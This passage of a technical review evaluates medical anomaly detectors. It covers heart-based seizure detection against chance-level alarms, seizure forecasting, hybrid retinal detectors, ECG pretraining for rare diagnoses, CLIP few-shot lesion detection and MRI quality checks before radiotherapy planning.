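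The thresholds were loose partly because the researchers tried to maximise sensitivity in per cent minus 0.4 times the number of false alarms an hour. Under this formula, finding four more seizures in a hundred offsets ten extra false alarms every hour. The formula came from an earlier SeizeIT2 competition, and it tolerates far more false alarms than a goal of two a week would allow.

Earlier heart-based detectors raised fewer false alarms than Reintjes and colleagues' methods. *The Prospects of Non-EEG Seizure Detection Devices in Dogs*, a review that also covers devices for people, lists one from 2017 that found 81.9% of 127 seizures with 47 false alarms a day, or about two an hour. Jeppesen and colleagues' smartphone-linked device had 2.5 a day in patients whose heart rate rose sharply. Reintjes and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier studies' smaller and more selected groups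 of patients. They tested their own methods only on patients whose data had not been used in training. About 56% of their patients had the sharp change in heart rate, and sensitivity was higher in that group, at 90.7% for TimeVQVAE-AD.

### How many seizures random alarms would find

With so many alarms, some will coincide with seizures by luck. Suppose a device raises alarms at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The number that fall in a window of T hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT. The chance that none falls there is exp(−λT), so the chance of at least one is

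1 − exp(−λT)

This matters most for the second set of results, for which Reintjes and colleagues scored the methods with a wider window, from five minutes before a seizure starts to three minutes after, because heart rhythm can change before a seizure and stay changed afterwards. With this window, TimeVQVAE-AD found 92.9% of seizures at 15.25 false alarms an hour. The window lasts 8 minutes, or 0.133 hours, so λT is 2.03, and random alarms at that rate would find 87%.

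The next table makes the same calculation for other results. For the narrow window it uses the average seizure length of 58 seconds.

| Detector | Signal | Window | False alarms per hour | Found by random alarms | Reported sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeVQVAE-AD | Heart | Seizure only | 26.1 | 34% | 82.8% |
| TimeVQVAE-AD, strict threshold | Heart | Seizure only | 8.6 | 13% | 36.9% |
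| Matrix Profile | Heart | Seizure only | 66.8 | 66% | 60.1% |
| Support vector machine | EEG | Seizure only | 11.0 | 16% | 71.1% |
| ChronoNet | EEG | Seizure only | 100.5 | 80% | 84.2% |
| TimeVQVAE-AD | Heart | 8 minutes | 15.3 | 87% | 92.9% |
| TimeVQVAE-AD, lax threshold | Heart | 8 minutes | 39.8 | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Matrix Profile | Heart | 8 minutes | 11.4 | 78% | 96.9% |
| MADRID | Heart | 8 minutes | 4.0 | 41% | 65.2% |

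TimeVQVAE-AD had higher sensitivity with the wide window than with the narrow one, but there it was only six points above chance, and with the lax threshold it did slightly worse than chance. Its narrow-window result was much stronger relative to chance. Matrix Profile, by contrast, did no better than random alarms during the seizures themselves but clearly better in the wide window, which supports the researchers' view that it reacts to changes before or after a seizure.

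ChronoNet is a poor basis for comparison. At 100 alarms an hour, random alarms would find nearly as many seizures, provided the other team scored alarms in the same way. The support vector machine is more than 50 percentage points above chance.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Alarms are independent of one another and equally likely at any moment. Real alarms bunch together when a patient is active, which lowers the chance figure, because several alarms then land in the same window. Merging neighbouring alarms, as these methods do, spreads them out and raises it. At 15.25 an hour, perfectly even alarms would come every four minutes and hit every 8-minute window.
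- All patients have the same rate. If rates differ, the average chance of a hit is lower than the formula gives, because the curve flattens as λ grows.
- An alarm is a single moment. If it lasts for some seconds, the window is effectively that much longer.
- The test seizures last 58 seconds each. If their lengths vary around that average, random alarms would find slightly fewer.

A better check would be to take each patient's real alarms, shift them all by the same random amount of time, count the hits, and repeat this many times. This preserves the bunching and spacing of the alarms. Until someone does this, the six-point margin for TimeVQVAE-AD should count as weak evidence.

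The SzCORE rules allow 90 seconds of slack around each seizure, but this hardly matters for the winner. A 90-second seizure has a three-minute window, and at the winner's 1.34 alarms a day, an alarm would fall in it by chance about 0.3% of the time, compared with 45% for STORM at 290 alarms a day.

### Forecasting seizures

Some researchers try to warn patients before a seizure starts, and their studies routinely include the chance calculation. Dana and Ahmed (2026), in *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting*, combined eight supervised models and tested them on CHB-MIT. They trained on 23 of the 24 sets of recordings, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each set. A warning counted if it came in the 30 minutes ending five minutes before the seizure.

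Dana and Ahmed aimed for no more than 1.0 false alarm an hour and chose the threshold using part of the data from the other patients. On that data, the system raised 0.95 false alarms an hour and caught 93% of seizures. On the patients left out, it raised 1.25 an hour and caught 72.8%. The false alarm rate ranged from zero in one patient to 2.01 an hour in another. The system probably missed the target partly because most of the patients in the data for choosing the threshold had also supplied training data, which made the models look more accurate there than they were. Dana and Ahmed acknowledge this flaw.

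Meeting the false-alarm target would have lowered sensitivity. For the 20 patients with a typical share of pre-seizure data, sensitivity was 74.2% at 1.24 false alarms an hour. When Dana and Ahmed chose each threshold using the test patient's own labels, which no clinic could do in advance, sensitivity was 60.9% at 0.95 false alarms an hour.

They used the Poisson formula with each patient's own alarm rate to calculate that random alarms would catch about 60 of the 141 seizures. Their system caught 97, and they put the probability of catching at least that many by chance at 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

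That comparison is too generous to the software, which can't raise another alarm for 30 minutes after each one. A 30-minute window therefore holds at most one alarm, and the chance of one is λ × 0.5. For a patient with 1.25 false alarms an hour, that is 63%, compared with 46% from the Poisson formula. At each patient's published rate, random alarms with the same silent period would catch about 84 of the 141 seizures.

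The other results are consistent with the smaller margin. The system made 97 detections in about 70 hours of pre-seizure recording, or 1.4 alarms an hour, hardly more than the 1.25 an hour at other times. Its AUROC for ranking individual 8-second stretches was 0.487, no better than guessing. Chance alone would produce 97 detections only about once in 200 tries if the seizures were independent. But 26 of the 141 seizures came from two patients, so they aren't independent, and the system detected 24 of those 26.

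## Combining labelled disease with a model of the normal

Developers can combine a detector trained on labelled disease with one trained only on healthy cases by averaging their scores. They can also train a single network on healthy cases before training it on labels, or use a one-class detector to stop unusual images before they reach a supervised model. The aim is to keep the supervised detector's sensitivity to known diseases and catch more of the diseases missing from its training data.

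### Averaging the two scores

In the eye benchmark, the supervised detector DRA did best overall but missed two in three macular holes, which were not among its training diseases. Lian and colleagues proposed a remedy called NFM-DRA, which adds a memory of features from healthy images:

f(X) = ½ [g(X) + DRA(X)]

Here X is the set of features from one image, DRA(X) is the supervised score and g(X) measures the distance from healthy images. As in PatchCore, the software measures how far each patch lies from the nearest stored healthy feature and keeps the largest distance. It then multiplies this distance by a factor that rises slightly if the nearest healthy feature is itself unusual. With b neighbouring features, the factor lies between 1 − 1/b and 1, so g is close to the plain distance.

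The formula gives each score a weight of one half but doesn't put the two on the same scale, so whichever score varies more between patients has more influence on the ranking. If the distances ranged over ten units and DRA's scores over one, the distances would almost entirely determine the order.

The earlier example with 100 measurements shows what averaging can gain and lose. Suppose a developer rescales both scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in healthy people, then averages them. The table gives the sensitivity at 95% specificity. The last row is for a rule that instead flags anyone with a high score on either detector. Each detector's threshold in that rule has a specificity of about 97.5%, so the two together raise false alarms in 5% of healthy people.

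| Detector | Known disease (feature 1 up by 3) | New, subtle disease (feature 2 up by 3) | New, gross disease (feature 2 up by 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 91% | 5% | 5% |
| One-class | 16% | 16% | 98% |
| Average of the two | 76% | 12% | 89% |
| High on either | 86% | 12% | 95% |

Averaging loses 15 percentage points on the known disease and gains only seven on a subtle new one, but it gains 84 on a gross new one. It is therefore worthwhile if the one-class detector is good at finding diseases missing from the labels. Flagging on either score does at least as well as averaging in every column, because an average dilutes a strong signal from one detector with ordinary variation from the other.

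On real images, NFM-DRA had the highest AUROC on both sets of retinal photographs and about the same AUROC as DRA on the OCT scans. Lian and colleagues report that it also ranked macular holes and swollen optic discs better than DRA. The table lists sensitivity and then specificity, in per cent, for NFM-DRA and DRA at the published thresholds.

| Test set | DRA | NFM-DRA |
|---|---|---|
| RIADD (photographs) | 68.3 / 90.3 | 54.0 / 99.3 |
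| JSIEC (photographs) | 80.0 / 94.7 | 78.6 / 100.0 |
| OCT 2017 | 100.0 / 98.4 | 99.9 / 97.6 |
| OCTDL | 98.9 / 15.1 | 95.9 / 61.4 |
| OCTID | 97.1 / 95.1 | 93.6 / 100.0 |

On RIADD, NFM-DRA's sensitivity was 14 points lower than DRA's, although its AUROC was higher. The AUROC covers every threshold, whereas the table gives sensitivity at only one, and a strict enough threshold can make a better detector miss more disease than a worse one. NFM-DRA's threshold was much stricter, flagging about five of the 669 healthy photographs where DRA flagged 65.

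A fair comparison would set both detectors to the same specificity, but the published table does not. If the scores of healthy and diseased photographs followed bell curves of equal width, NFM-DRA would find about 90% of the diseased photographs at DRA's specificity of 90.3%. If the diseased scores were twice as spread out as the healthy ones, it would find about 75%. Both figures are above DRA's 68.3%, so NFM-DRA is probably the better detector.

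A clinic that used the published threshold would not get that benefit. At that threshold, NFM-DRA found only 22.2% of macular holes, compared with 32.7% for DRA, even though it was built partly because macular holes were being missed. It found 17.4% of cases of optic disc cupping, compared with 48.4% for DRA. In a clinic that sees 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, NFM-DRA would find 54 of the ill and flag six healthy people, so 90% of its flags would be correct, compared with 44% for DRA. But about one in 20 of the people it cleared would be ill. The published threshold therefore suits a test that confirms disease, but a screening service would need a lower one.

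Averaging did help with the threshold that failed on OCTDL. Specificity rose from 15.1% to 61.4%, while sensitivity fell by three points. PatchCore, which uses healthy features alone, had reached a specificity of only 45.2%. Among 900 healthy patients, false alarms would fall from 764 to about 350. One possible reason is that the new scans raised DRA's scores for healthy eyes and averaging halved that rise. The improvement may also partly reflect how the team chose the thresholds.

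### Pretraining on normal heart recordings

A network can also learn what is normal first and then learn the labelled diseases. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, using 1,089,367 ECGs recorded at a Shanghai hospital between 2012 and 2021. Cardiologists had labelled them with 116 diagnoses and other findings. The team trained on recordings up to 2020 and tested on those from 2021.

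In pretraining, the software hides parts of a ten-second normal recording and parts of one heartbeat from it, and the network restores both. The network also predicts σ, the error to expect at each point, and training minimises

(x − x̂)² / σ + log σ

summed over all points, where x is the recorded value and x̂ the restored one. For a given squared error e, this sum is smallest when σ = e. The anomaly score is (x − x̂)² / σ, which allows for expected errors as some of the image autoencoders do.

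The network also predicts the patient's age, sex, heart rate and the usual ECG timing measurements. Huang and colleagues' claim that this stage needs no diagnostic labels is only partly true. Somebody had to identify the normal recordings, and a few diagnoses, such as first-degree heart block, are little more than a timing measurement outside its normal range.

The next stage trains a classifier to output a probability for each diagnosis. Huang and colleagues either froze the pretrained network, so that only the classifier learned from the labels, or trained both together (joint training). They compared the results with those from the same kind of classifier without pretraining and from other kinds of pretraining, including MoCo, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same recording. The table gives AUROCs.

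| Test recordings | Number | No pretraining | MoCo | Normal first, frozen | Normal first, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 common types | 183,810 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.969 |
| 36 uncommon types | 5,253 | 0.932 | 0.947 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| 43 rare types | 386 | 0.858 | 0.808 | 0.914 | 0.947 |
| PTB-XL (Europe) | 2,198 | 0.858 | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Renji Hospital, Shanghai | 1,385 | 0.773 | 0.788 | 0.790 | 0.854 |

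The gain was largest for the rare types, each with fewer than 400 cases in the whole collection. Frozen features left sensitivity for these types almost unchanged (87.7%, against 87.6% without pretraining) but raised specificity from 76.2% to 91.2%. Joint training raised sensitivity to 92.2% and specificity to 92.5%.

MoCo nearly matched joint training on common types but was the worst method on rare ones, so the kind of pretraining seems to matter. The best rival pretraining method, TSL, is also an anomaly detector, and it scored 0.893 on the rare types. The frozen version, which scored 0.914, is the fairer comparison because the team describes the rivals as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Its advantage over TSL is about 0.02, whereas the paper emphasises an advantage of 0.054.

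### How much the rare-type result can bear

The 386 rare test recordings are spread very unevenly across 43 types. Six types, including ventricular fibrillation, have no test recordings, another six have one each, and only 15 have more than ten. Only four types have at least 29 cases, the minimum needed to show a sensitivity of 90% if the software misses none. Four of the 43 "rare" types, such as muscle artefact and a detached lead, are recording faults rather than heart conditions.

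Huang and colleagues appear to have averaged sensitivity over rare types, so a type with one test recording counts as much as a type with 50. The margin of error on the 92.2% sensitivity is 8.6 points, which is what a sample of 37 would give, and 37 rare types had at least one test recording. If joint training caught just two single-recording types that the plain classifier missed, the average would rise by 5.4 points, more than the reported gain of 4.6 points.

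The rare-type figures are therefore weak evidence on their own. The uncommon types are better evidence, because their figure also rose, from 0.932 to 0.977, across 5,253 recordings.

Specificity is also a problem for rare diagnoses. The set of 386 contains no normal ECGs, and it is unclear from the paper whether the 92.5% specificity comes from that set or from all the test recordings. If it holds for ordinary patients, the software would wrongly assign each rare diagnosis to about 14,000 of the 189,440 test recordings, while the average rare type has about ten true cases among them. Cardiologists could not review that many false alarms. A short list of the most likely diagnoses for each recording would be more practical.

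The results from other hospitals provide little evidence about rare disease. For PTB-XL, the team retrained the last layer of the network on the new data, and joint training raised sensitivity from 77.4% to 83.5% and specificity from 79.0% to 84.8%. For the Renji recordings they retrained nothing, and sensitivity rose from 72.6% to 84.2%. Most of the Renji recordings show pacemaker rhythms, heart attacks, blocked conduction or other familiar problems, and only one has a label from the rare group, although Huang and colleagues describe the set as atypical cases. The results on both external sets support the claim that pretraining improves robustness, although AUROC at Renji was still 0.11 lower than in the main test.

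Performance was fairly consistent across patient groups. AUROC differed by 0.008 between men and women. But specificity was 78% in children under ten and 85% in people over 90, compared with more than 90% at other ages, so healthy people in these two age groups would be more likely to get a false alarm.

### What the anomaly score can do by itself

The pretrained network also gives each ECG an anomaly score without a classifier. This score separated normal from abnormal recordings with an AUROC of 0.912, a sensitivity of 84.2% and a specificity of 83.0%. Four older one-class methods had lower AUROCs on the same recordings: 0.566 for TranAD, 0.601 for AnoTran, 0.653 for BeatGAN and 0.824 for TSL. On the rare types, the network's score was only slightly better than TSL (0.896 against 0.888).

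Most of the improvement came from hiding and restoring parts of the signal. Reconstructing the whole recording scored 0.779, and hiding parts of it raised the score to 0.882. Adding single heartbeats raised it to 0.905. Predicting age, sex and timing, the method named in the paper's title, added 0.003 overall and 0.013 on the rare types.

The gap of about 0.05 between the anomaly score's 0.912 and the classifier's 0.964 over all diagnoses does not measure how much labels add, because the two figures come from different tasks. The anomaly score is used to separate normal recordings from abnormal ones. The classifier's figure is an average over more than 100 tasks, each of which separates recordings that show one particular condition from recordings that don't, including those of patients with other diseases.

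An anomaly score that ranked every abnormal ECG above every normal one, but could not tell diseases apart, would have an AUROC of 1 for separating normal from abnormal recordings. Its AUROC for detecting any single rare diagnosis would be only about 0.75, because about half of the other recordings are normal and would always rank below a true case, while the rest are abnormal and would rank below it only half the time.

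The score also shows which part of a recording looks abnormal. Its Dice against cardiologists' markings on 500 ECGs was 0.653. This overstates how well it locates abnormalities, because AnoTran had a Dice of 0.511 despite ranking the points little better than chance (AUROC 0.525). The marked areas must be large, which makes them easy to overlap.

### The trial with cardiologists

Huang and colleagues also tested the software on 238 ECGs from the emergency department of Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, in what they call a simulated clinical environment. Six cardiologists read recordings as fast as possible, without a time limit, or with the software's five most likely diagnoses in front of them. A senior cardiologist determined the correct diagnoses.

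| | Doctor in a hurry | Doctor, no time limit | Software alone | Doctor with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, common types | 62.6% | 74.7% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| Specificity, common types | 99.2% | 97.3% | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Sensitivity, less common types | 34.7% | 46.9% | 59.2% | 71.4% |
| Specificity, less common types | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

With the software's list, doctors got the main diagnosis right in 84.0% of cases, compared with 77.3% without it, and took 36 seconds less on average. On the less common types, doctors using the list did better than either the software alone or unaided doctors, which suggests that doctors and the software make different errors.

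The less common types in the trial all belong to the "uncommon" group, so it did not test the rare conditions that motivated the method. The percentages for these types are consistent with doctors finding 23 of 49 cases unaided and 35 with the software. The difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but some of it could come from a more skilled doctor having used the software. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining Enhances Long-tail ECG Diagnosis* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), describes different cardiologists reading with and without the software.

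The software's own sensitivity on these types was 59.2%, far below the 93.7% it reached on uncommon types in the main test. Its specificity was higher in the trial (98.6% against 93.8%), so a stricter setting probably explains part of the drop.

### A handful of labels and a network trained on other pictures

Pretraining on a million ECGs is out of reach for most hospitals, but a developer can start from a network that somebody else has trained on ordinary pictures. Several recent detectors use CLIP, the network trained to match pictures with written descriptions. The software keeps CLIP frozen and trains small added layers, called adapters, on a few labelled scans. It scores each patch of a scan by whether its features lie closer to the description of a normal scan or of an abnormal one:

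p = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ · u · (a_A − a_N)))

Here u is the patch's feature vector after the adapter, a_A and a_N are the vectors CLIP produces for the abnormal and normal descriptions, and τ sets how sharply the score changes.

Miao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Vision Foundation Model Priors with CLIP for Spatial-aware Few-shot Anomaly Detection*, built such a detector, Spatial-FAD. It uses information from a second network, DINOv3, about which patches belong to the same structure, and it reads each scan in overlapping windows to keep fine detail. Its final score is another average, of three terms: the comparison with the descriptions, the distance from 50 typical healthy patches, and the similarity to four or five typical diseased ones. On liver scans with four labelled images of each kind, the last two terms added 0.027 to Dice, about half the 0.055 gain from DINOv3.

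The table gives averages over liver tumours on CT, retinal swelling on OCT and brain tumours on MRI. Each cell shows the AUROC for whole images, then the Dice score. MediCLIP learns from healthy images with artificial damage, and the other three methods learn from images of real disease.

| Labelled images of each kind | MediCLIP | MVFA | MadCLIP | Spatial-FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.864 / 0.291 | 0.884 / 0.223 | 0.912 / 0.313 | 0.914 / 0.432 |
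| 4 | 0.848 / 0.296 | 0.899 / 0.442 | 0.919 / 0.384 | 0.937 / 0.557 |
| 8 | 0.870 / 0.300 | 0.917 / 0.455 | 0.939 / 0.479 | 0.945 / 0.568 |
| 16 | 0.879 / 0.300 | 0.918 / 0.432 | 0.938 / 0.520 | 0.960 / 0.620 |

Two labelled scans of each kind were enough for the two best detectors to reach an AUROC above 0.9. Labels mattered more for outlining disease than for detecting it. MediCLIP's Dice stayed at 0.30 regardless of the number of images, while the detectors trained on real lesions kept improving with more images, except for MVFA at 16 images.

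These figures probably overstate how well the detectors perform. Miao and colleagues used different settings for each dataset, including a special one for brain scans with two labelled images, and a hospital with only two labelled images would have no way to find such settings. Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, point out that the released versions of MVFA and MadCLIP choose their final network by its results on the test images. Results for the same method also differ a lot between papers. MVFA's Dice on brain tumours was between 0.03 and 0.28 in Miao and colleagues' tests but 0.483 in the *MedSAD-CLIP* comparison.

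Detectors trained with few labels also remain poor at outlining some lesions. With 16 labelled tumours, Spatial-FAD reached a Dice score of 0.397 on brain scans. The denoising autoencoder reached 0.711 with no labelled tumours, though on different slices and with the best possible threshold.

Basaran and colleagues tested whether the written descriptions help. They trained detectors on seven medical datasets and replaced the descriptions with random vectors separated by the same angle. With 16 healthy and 16 diseased images, the average AUROC was 0.963 with the correct medical descriptions, 0.963 with the random vectors and 0.961 with descriptions of the wrong organ.

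The formula for p explains why. Only the difference a_A − a_N affects the score. Training can rotate the adapter's output to follow any direction of this difference, so the detector doesn't need the information in the direction. Rotation cannot change the length of the difference, which together with τ sets how strongly the score reacts. When Basaran and colleagues changed that strength in MVFA, its AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.737, and it recovered to 0.945 when they restored the strength but not the words. A developer with a few labelled scans therefore gains little by asking doctors to write better descriptions, because the detector learns what disease looks like from the scans.

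Basaran and colleagues used 16 healthy images and artificial damage in place of real disease. Their average AUROC was 0.834, and their AUROC on chest X-rays with a dozen kinds of abnormality was 0.693. The average comes from three datasets other than those behind the 0.963, so the drop from 0.963 to 0.834 does not measure the value of the disease labels.

Some detectors need only healthy examples of a new organ. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Distillation for Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, train one network to imitate a pretrained one on healthy images of several organs. To handle a new organ without retraining, the software compares each patient's scan with two, four or eight healthy scans, giving more weight to those most relevant to that patient. Dong and colleagues report that this beat older one-class methods given the same few scans. Those methods were weak baselines, since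 PatchCore, given eight healthy images, had AUROCs between 0.596 and 0.781 on five sets of medical images.

### Checking images before another model reads them

A supervised model gives an answer for any image, even one unlike its training images. A one-class detector can check the image first and send unusual ones to a person. Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, built such a check for prostate radiotherapy. Some hospitals plan this treatment from MRI alone, using software to turn the MRI into an artificial CT scan and calculate the radiation dose from it.

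Kadhim and colleagues report an error in a patient with a metal hip implant. The metal erased part of the MRI signal, and the approved software filled the gap with soft tissue, leaving out both bone and metal. The manufacturer does not intend the product for patients with implants, but the software still produced an image.

The checking model was trained on scans of 384 prostate patients from one scanner. Like TimeVQVAE-AD, the heart-signal detector described earlier, it turns the data into symbols and trains a network to fill in hidden ones. For a new scan, it rebuilds a "healed" image from the filled-in symbols and compares it with the original. It also uses the network to calculate how improbable each actual symbol is. The anomaly score is the number of pixels that exceed a limit on either measure. Comparison with the healed image worked best for faults across the whole picture, such as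 motion and noise, while the symbol probabilities worked best for local objects such as implants.

| Test | Abnormal scans | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvis, simulated faults (motion, noise, blur and others) | 242 | 0.97 |
| Pelvis, real anomalies (implants, cropped images, wrong settings and others) | 36 | 0.95 |
| Brain, real anomalies | 255 | 0.81 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the check caught about 91% of both the simulated and the real pelvic anomalies. If one scan in 100 has a fault, it would flag about nine faulty scans and 50 good ones in every 1,000, which is a tolerable number to review for a department that would otherwise look at all of them or none.

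The model missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer, a cushion that doctors inject to protect the rectum. Missing five of 36 cases limits sensitivity to 86%, so the 91% reported for real anomalies must leave out some cases or come from a different setting. The 5% false-positive rate comes from at most 49 normal patients, of whom the check flagged two or three. Kadhim and colleagues say that each site and scanner needs its own threshold.

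The study did not test whether the check prevents mistakes. A blurred scan might still give a good artificial CT, and a scan that passes might give a bad one. Testing this would mean running the planning software on both flagged and unflagged scans and comparing the errors.

The brain result shows why the method is harder to use in front of a disease detector. Many of the brain anomalies were tumours, swelling or traces of surgery, which a diagnostic model should read. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.81 would mean catching only about a third of the anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate. The test used the slice with the largest marked abnormality, so a check on whole scans could do worse. If the hospital sends every stopped scan to a radiologist, this amounts to flagging on either score, as in the example with 100 measurements. If it rejects them as bad images,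 it could exclude the sickest patients.

A one-class detector can also be used to decide when to retrain a supervised one. Shi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Unsupervised Identification and Replay-based Detection (UIRD) for New Category Anomaly Detection*, apply this to heartbeats in ECGs. A network reconstructs each beat, and a large reconstruction error marks the beat as a new type. The software collects these beats and retrains the classifier on them, together with artificial examples of the older types, so the hospital doesn't have to store all its past recordings. To make an artificial beat, it picks a random point on the line between a real beat and a similar one of the same type.

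In their tests the new types arrived one at a time, starting with the one that had the most examples. On a ward, several new types could arrive together, mixed with beats distorted by movement or a loose electrode, and the rebuilding error would be high for all of them. A cardiologist would have to sort and name the collected beats before retraining, or the classifier would learn to label noise as disease.
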